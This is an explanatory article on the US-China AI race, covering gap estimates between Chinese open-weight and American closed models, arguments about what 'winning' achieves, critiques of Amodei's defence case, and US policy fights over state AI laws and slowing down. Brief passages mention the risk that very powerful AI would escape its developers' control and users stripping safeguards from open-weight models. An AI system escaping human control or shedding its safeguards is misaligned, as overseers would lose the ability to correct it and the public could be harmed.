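# The AI race with China and what winning it is for

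## What is the AI race with China?

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China for the most capable artificial intelligence and the advantages each side expects from it. Companies do most of the work. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private firms and university researchers created modern AI, and both countries' armed forces have mostly adapted civilian products. This contrast has been familiar since at least about 2020, when it appeared in the Belfer Center's essay *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* Washington influences the race mainly by limiting what Chinese companies can buy, while the Chinese party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, sets national targets and backs chosen firms.

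The AI race with China has no agreed finish line. Axios reported in July 2025, in *AI's global race in the dark*, that different promoters of the race hope for research breakthroughs, control of the technical standards that other countries adopt, or the first AI to surpass human intelligence. Most measurements track something narrower, the time by which one side's best models lead the other's.

### Models, chips and copies

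A large language model is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers build one by adjusting its parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until it can predict enormous amounts of text well. They then train it further on particular skills such as programming. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and models lose that status quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 in a comparison by the firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

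Training and running such models takes compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones, and Chinese developers cannot get enough of them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that electricity is of little use to an AI company without advanced chips and memory, where China remains far behind. Qian is responding to the common argument that cheap power favours China, which generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. The chip shortage also slows research, because Chinese laboratories have fewer chips for testing new ideas. The United States maintains the shortage with export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of goods such as AI chips to foreign buyers or require a licence for it.

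A company that has trained a model can keep the model's parameters, or weights, private and let customers use it only through the company's own service. This is called a closed model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while the leading Chinese companies mostly publish theirs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains the consequences of this choice. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls, and users can remove any built-in safeguards. Users also get a cheap tool that no provider can change or take away. One long run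 of the institute's simulated hacking exercise cost about $85 with either of two Claude models from the American company Anthropic, and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can query a closed model can collect its answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" ways, The Korea Times reported. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation contributes. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it, since Moonshot had also built an unusually large model.

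The main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), SpaceXAI (Grok) and Meta. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce company Alibaba (Qwen). In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects ranked the American and Chinese developers together by their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places, Moonshot came third, and Z.ai came fifth, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The Chinese companies have far fewer staff. By Qian's account, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

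### The race up to 2025

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which most Chinese had thought beyond any machine. The Belfer Center essay compares the effect on China to Sputnik's effect on the United States. President Xi Jinping concluded that China had to lead in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi's government also picked five national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Only Alibaba appears in the Interconnects ranking nine years later, so the state's early choices are a poor guide to which companies matter now.

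American alarm began soon after the plan. About two years before ChatGPT, the Belfer Center essay forecast that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. It based this on China's strength in mobile payments, face recognition, patents and numbers of computer science graduates, but expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors.

The United States began using that lead as a policy tool on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department started requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The department has revised the rules several times since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made language models the centre of the competition.

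On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first such model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT as the most popular in Apple's store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20 per cent within days, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts. R1 was also cheaper to use than comparable American models. Investors and officials had assumed that a Chinese company short of chips could not come so close to American companies, and much American talk of China "catching up" still stems from that week.

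In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own national plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which covers regulation, data centres and exports. At the launch event President Trump said America started the AI race and "is going to win it".

### How far apart the two sides are

The most recent measure, from 3 December 2026, is Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It takes each major open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. That puts China about three months behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases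 a better model, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured.

Other estimates are longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. President Trump claimed a much longer lead on 26 September, at the end of a summit with Xi. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

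These people are not all comparing the same things. Raschka and Barry compare open-weight models with closed ones, which works as a comparison of China with the United States only because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. (The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.) Their method would miss a strong Chinese model whose developer kept it closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI has also compared the countries directly, on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. In data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

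The choice of test matters at least as much. Developers can tune a model to public problems, or its training data may include the answers because they are on the internet. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a well-known public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test that the centre wrote, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 78. Overall, the centre rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

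Results vary most in hacking. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely followed coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Days later Xinmei Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2 per cent in an evaluation of hacking ability on which the top American models averaged 76.2. AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short security problems and in simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short problems and by nearly seven in the networks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so China was gaining on those tests. Experts disagree even about a single model. Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while the US standards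 agency NIST estimated about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The starkest contradictions arise because some estimates measure the gap in points and others in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", based on a 2.7 per cent American lead in score in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). A small difference in score can still take months to make up, and where every good model scores near the maximum, as on the school-level mathematics tests that CAISI used, a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. By the Stanford measure, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, but Raschka estimates that it was 130 days behind at release. The amount of progress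 in a month also varies. Thezvi, who guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, remarked that the gap is now fewer months but that "the months are denser", because models improve faster than they did.

The real American lead is probably longer than the one measured from public models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and American companies hold back more than Chinese ones. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model, which is especially good at hacking, for fear of misuse. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 for safety testing, but only for two weeks.

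Trump did not say how he measured the one-year lead he claimed, and he made the remark while explaining why he did not want to share American AI with China. The lead might be that long if unreleased models are counted, though almost nobody can check. For released models, the 2026 estimates range from about two to seven months, and the estimators have their own leanings. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a similar figure of four months for the first part of 2026, so advocacy probably doesn't explain Mozilla's result. China's best public models are probably three to seven months behind, and further behind on unfamiliar problems than on famous ones.

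These figures don't measure how many copies of a model a company or an army can run at once, which depends on compute. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, so a country short of chips can run fewer such installations, however well the model scores.

They also don't settle how long a lead the United States needs. Qian put that question to people in Washington who favoured stricter export controls, and none had a clear answer. The answer depends on what the lead is for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one reason early in 2025 when he argued for controls on chip sales. He said DeepSeek was "beholden to an authoritarian government" that would act with fewer restraints if it could match the United States in AI. On this view, a free society must stay ahead to defend itself. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and so has a commercial interest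 in this conclusion, but that does not make the argument wrong. Axios raised a more awkward problem in July 2025, that many Americans had come to see their own government as increasingly authoritarian. If freedom is the reason to win the race, it matters how the United States tries to win. A government that forced companies to serve it and watched its citizens as the Chinese party-state does might no longer have that reason.

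## What is winning supposed to achieve?

On 14 September 2026 President Trump attacked critics of AI and data centres on Truth Social. He wrote that only China was happy about the critics, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the post, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he did not explain what the winner would gain. Americans who want to beat China have at least six different goals, and a policy that serves one can damage another.

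### Aims that share a word

Political speeches usually present national primacy as the aim of winning, and they usually promise prosperity along with it. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a race for "global dominance" and promises that victory will make Americans richer and safer. Trump has also predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. But a country can prosper without primacy by using machines that foreigners invented, as many countries did with the steam engine.

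A commercial aim is easier to measure. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", who said America wins if 80 per cent of the world uses its "tech stack" and loses if 80 per cent uses China's. The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models.

Sales also serve another aim, which is to gain the power to set rules. On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the government predicts that the country with the largest AI industry and customer base will set global standards. These can be technical, such as how engineers test a system, or political, such as what a government may do with it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is mostly about political standards.

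Others want military advantage, meaning better intelligence, faster decisions and more capable weapons than China's. Some want an advantage so large that no rival could ever reverse it. The last aim, which sounds more modest, is for free societies to be able to defend themselves.

Chip sales show how these aims conflict. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Sacks and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both want America to win, but by Sacks's definition a Chinese customer for American chips is a small victory, while Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings.

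Kahl and Mitre, two American defence analysts, divide the competition into five races. The United States has a narrow lead in innovation, which gets most of the attention, but they think its position is weaker elsewhere. In national security, China requires civilian companies to cooperate with its army, while American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. In industry, China installs more robots than any other country and runs "dark factories" that need no human workers. Abroad, it offers cheap, adequate AI systems to developing countries that American investors neglect. The fifth is a race to the bottom in which both sides cut corners on safety, and the sensible course is to stay out of it. A country could build the best model and still lose to one that made better use of a slightly worse model.

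Anthropic has a similar list of four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, which means keeping politics stable while AI changes the economy. It ranks intelligence first but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The introduction to the Trump administration's plan, which the think tank Center for a New American Security reprints in *Noteworthy* (2025), instead likens the contest to the space race, which Americans generally consider won with the Moon landing. Citizens may put up with emergency measures until a war is over, but in a contest without a finish line, a government has no obvious date for ending them.

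Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something like a finish line in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, or a lead of months if AI improved itself very quickly. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its forces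 with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The comparison leaves out manufacturing. The coalition fought with weapons that had already been built and that its soldiers had trained with, while the leading country in Aschenbrenner's scenario would still have to manufacture its many inventions. He answers that robots will do the manufacturing too, but that would favour the country with the most robots, which according to Kahl and Mitre is China.

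### The defence argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator could do with a police force of perfectly obedient robots. Amodei bases the defence argument on the same fear, and makes it most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The argument concerns what he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought then that it might be only a year or two away, though possibly much further. If AI stalls well short of that level, most of the argument loses its force.

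Amodei notes that every autocrat so far has needed other people, such as police officers, soldiers and informers, to carry out orders. Most people have some limit to the cruelty they will take part in. Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule in Romania collapsed in December 1989 when the army changed sides. A ruler whose enforcers were machines would not face that danger.

Amodei lists four tools that could replace the enforcers. Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, could replace soldiers. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen at home. AI surveillance could replace informers by breaking into almost any computer, reading the world's messages and listing everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Propaganda could make force less necessary, because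 an AI companion that someone had used for years would be far better at changing their opinions than a television channel. Finally, a ruler could ask the AI for strategic advice on combining the other three tools. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor.

The same tools would also work against other countries. Amodei thinks that if one country's armed forces controlled such a system and other countries had nothing comparable, a war would resemble one "between humans and mice". The Chinese Communist Party worries him most, because China is second only to the United States in AI, is an autocracy and already uses advanced technology to watch its people. He worries next about democracies that are strong in AI, then about less democratic states that merely host large data centres, and then about AI companies, though he admits this last concern is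 awkward to write about as the head of one.

So far this is an argument for not being defenceless. To justify being ahead, it also needs the premise that AI can increasingly build better AI. Each generation of models helps to design and train the next, so the leader's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up, and Amodei wants to ensure that no authoritarian country enters this loop first. A year earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he described two possible worlds. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to the military and has a huge industrial base. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

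There is little sign yet of a runaway lead. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, so the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI development had begun in a weak form. China's measured lag in released models has not grown since and is still only a few months. The loop may strengthen later, and the gap may be wider between private models, which outsiders cannot test.

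Amodei considers two reasons for thinking that free countries would be safe even without a lead. One is nuclear deterrence, since a country facing conquest by drones could threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. An attacker might also doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. Or it might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so slowly that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. Amodei admits that all of this may prove infeasible but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. He attaches no probability to any of these scenarios. They are a good reason to protect submarines and satellites better, as he says in a footnote, but a weaker reason to assume that deterrence will fail.

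The other reason is that defences may improve along with attacks. Drones can shoot down drones, and AI that finds holes in software can also help to close them. Amodei accepts this but argues that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build such defences, so everything depends on the balance of power in AI. This is his better reply, and there is already a small example of it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. With its help Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in the whole of 2025, according to Anthropic, which is promoting its own product. A few months' lead helped the defenders in this case, because if a Chinese company had built the model first, the party-state could have used it while those bugs were still open.

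Comparable AI would be enough for that kind of defence, but Amodei asks for much more. He wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "predominance" in AI, so that it could contain autocracies as well as defend against them. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, he also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reports. Part of his reason is that a balance of power would not protect people living under autocracies. Each bloc could repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the people would have no powerful AI to resist with.

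An American lead does less to solve that problem than to prevent conquest. Unless the lead were permanent, it would only delay the party-state's access to such tools. Amodei says that the goal is to prevent Chinese military dominance and that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But to Beijing, a lead that is as large as possible and possibly permanent looks much like the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner wanted.

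### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic illustrated the argument with two scenarios. Both assume that Amodei's country of geniuses, or something close to it, exists by 2028. In the first, American officials have closed the gaps in the export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China won't have anything like the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI, strengthen their computer defences and bargain with Beijing.

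In the second scenario Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies and agencies adopt them faster than American ones do. State hackers gain more access to other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives the party-state significant influence over those markets.

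The case for a long lead rests mainly on chips. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, its main Chinese rival, which forecasts that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total processing power of those Nvidia makes, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so the American advantage is larger than this. Another estimate in the paper is that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls. These figures count against Aschenbrenner's expectation in 2024 that China had a reasonable chance of making adequate chips on a large scale within a few years.

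But Huawei's output is only part of China's compute. Chinese companies also use American chips, some imported legally and some smuggled. Anthropic mentions reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

A large lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equally large lead in models either. If Huawei makes a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia makes and Chinese models are still only months behind, something else is helping China keep up. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a broader explanation, comparing Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories distil American models, but they also copy efficient methods that Americans have already proved, read researchers'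 blog posts and pick up ideas circulating in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way.

That barely reaches the low end of Anthropic's range. The US government also cannot stop Chinese engineers from learning from public blog posts. A 12-month lead by 2028 seems possible but difficult. A 24-month lead would probably require a much wider gap in compute or runaway AI self-improvement, which has not happened so far.

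The scenarios also leave out a world in which the two countries live with rough parity and one in which an American government abuses its lead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* made a similar complaint about Amodei's two worlds in early 2025. Its writer would reluctantly choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one but did not accept that these were the only choices. Amodei wrote at length about limits on democratic governments in his January essay, but Anthropic's three recommendations in May concern chips, distillation and the export of American AI, and none would limit what Washington may do with the lead.

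### The case against

Critics point out that the people who make the argument profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI. Anthropic has a clear interest in export controls, which hold back some of its cheapest competitors. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, adds that Amodei gains even from his warnings, since they make his product sound powerful.

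A motive is a reason to check the premises, and some of them do need checking, but it can't show that they are false. Chip makers have the opposite interest, and some defenders of their sales to China also talk about winning. It is more useful to examine the premises themselves, as Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, does in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a slightly better model becomes military domination, and why models should matter more than factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control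 it.

Amodei can answer the last point only in part. He treats loss of control as a separate danger, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gives it as one reason to slow down. He has no good answer to the question of how large the lead should be. "As large as possible" does not specify an amount, and nobody has shown how many months of lead would keep a free country safe.

Another objection is that Amodei takes a democracy's good conduct for granted. In its simplest form this is unfair, since he ranks democracies second on his list of dangers, but Current Affairs makes a sharper version. It argues that "autocratic" describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should worry about whether a state is aggressive. On that measure it considers the United States much worse than China, citing the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats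 to take Greenland, among other examples. The limits Amodei proposes for democratic governments mostly protect their own citizens. For the rest of the world, he offers little beyond an international taboo on the worst abuses, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons.

The magazine goes too far when it calls the threat from China baseless. China claims Taiwan, a democracy of some 23 million people, and for them that is hardly an internal matter. And if Amodei is right about enforcers, the distinction between autocratic and aggressive weakens, because a ruler who no longer needs willing soldiers has one less reason to avoid war. Still, the defence argument depends on an assumption about how the United States will treat other countries, which its supporters seldom defend.

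The most serious objection to trying to get far ahead is that it makes war more likely. The mechanism is a security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival sees preparation for an attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. China's reaction to Amodei's September essay fits the pattern. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that China will not accept any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants Washington to be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. The risk of war also rises because a government that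 expected its rival to be able to disarm it in two years would have a reason to act before then.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on AI, even suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising. He argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that the only atomic bombs ever used in war were dropped while the United States had a monopoly. But that is a single case from a war already under way, and the Americans did not use the bomb on the Soviet Union in the four years of monopoly that followed. The example is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of establishing a rule. The critics' argument is strongest against seeking a decisive advantage, and much weaker against keeping up or using a short lead to repair software.

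### Which aims limit the means

The aims also differ in what they permit at home. If the aim is primacy, only the ranking matters, and a government that seized its AI laboratories could still come first. Someone who cares about world sales might hesitate, but only for the commercial reason that foreign customers may not trust products from such a country. Military advantage gives a government a reason to force companies to cooperate. Kahl and Mitre consider China's mandatory cooperation between companies and the army a structural advantage. They recommend partnership for the United States, but a strategist who wanted only superiority would be tempted to copy China's approach. A permanent advantage would seem to justify almost any temporary measure. The aim of setting the rules might limit what a government does at home, depending on the rules.

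The defence aim is different because it is meant to preserve a society whose members can oppose their government. If that society is lost along the way, the policy has failed even if American models are two years ahead. Amodei reaches the same conclusion, since he would allow every defensive use of AI "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His premise about enforcers also supports it, because an elected government depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order too, and tools that free Xi Jinping from that dependence would also free an American president from it.

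The defence aim still allows some compulsion. Free countries tax their citizens and have conscripted them, and a country that did neither might be conquered and lose its freedom. But under this aim, forcing a company or watching a citizen is always a loss of freedom, and a government has to show that the safety it gains is worth it.

RedState reports that Trump wrote in the same post as the slogan that the only "guardrail" AI needs is a strong and smart president. That is consistent enough with the goal of America coming first. But anyone who shares Amodei's fear of an arsenal with too few "fingers on the button" would see a single strong president as part of the danger.

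## How does the China argument shape US policy?

American officials rarely say which of these aims they have in mind. They usually start from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China and go straight to the policy they want. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) describes technology executives and members of Congress uniting around the subject at a forum in March.

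They agree much less about what to do. People have used the same premise to defend all seven policies in the table, and several of those policies conflict.

| Policy | How it would keep America ahead | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | Companies work faster under one light set of rules | Trump, technology trade groups |
| Refuse to slow AI development | China would not slow down too | Trump, Representatives Guthrie and Lieu |
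| Slow down, but keep China further behind | A long lead leaves time for safety work | Amodei |
| Sell AI chips to China | Chinese companies come to depend on American technology | Nvidia, David Sacks |
| Withhold AI chips from China | Chinese companies run short of compute | Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties |
| Speed up permits for data centres and power supply | China is building electricity supply faster | Trump, OpenAI |
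| Loosen copyright limits on training AI | Chinese developers ignore such limits | Trump, OpenAI |

### Fewer rules at home

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. The order had required developers, among other things, to notify the government when they built a model that might endanger national security. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, according to Transformer.

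Six months later the administration made removing "red tape" the first item in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that slow AI down and review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier cases against companies. It also recommended steering AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" laws.

The promise mattered because Congress had just rejected a more drastic measure. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress passed nothing, and Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December.

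The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the China argument most plainly. In it, Trump wrote that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding cuts. Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump left some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own purchases of AI.

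Officials also put pressure on individual states. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. It would have required the biggest companies to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the legislature after a White House office called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by more than two to one. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it but before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy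 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC thinks the new law drops important testing requirements.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some basis. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But the link to China is weak. Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, yet the heaviest duties in the Utah bill fell on companies earning at least $500 million a year. He objected to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" because, he said, it might make AI models give false answers. That might be a good reason to oppose the law, but it doesn't show that the law would help China overtake the United States.

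The trade group's economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the federal budget. Supporting the China argument would require an estimate of how many months state laws would take off the American lead, and neither the order nor the economist provides one.

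The dispute returned to Congress in June 2026, when a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposal. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum. Stricter state laws would then survive, although overriding them was what the industry most wanted from a national law.

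### No slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that some guardrails might be necessary but named none. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", as long as the country did not lose its edge.

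Trump went further on 26 September, after his summit with Xi. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

This reasoning is odd, because a large lead would make a slowdown less risky. If the United States is at least a year ahead, as CBS News quoted Trump saying the same day, it could pause for three months and still have a large lead. The argument is stronger if China is only three to seven months behind, as outsiders measure it, because a unilateral six-month pause could then use up most or all of the American lead. Trump could reply that a lead is easier to lose than to regain, but then he would need to explain why the size of the lead matters at all.

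Opposition to a slowdown extends beyond Trump's supporters. On 8 October 2026 Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that slowing AI development was not an option, MeriTalk reported. Guthrie argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". He also opposed doing nothing, and both men wanted developers to keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. Lieu has introduced a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain AI systems. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators.

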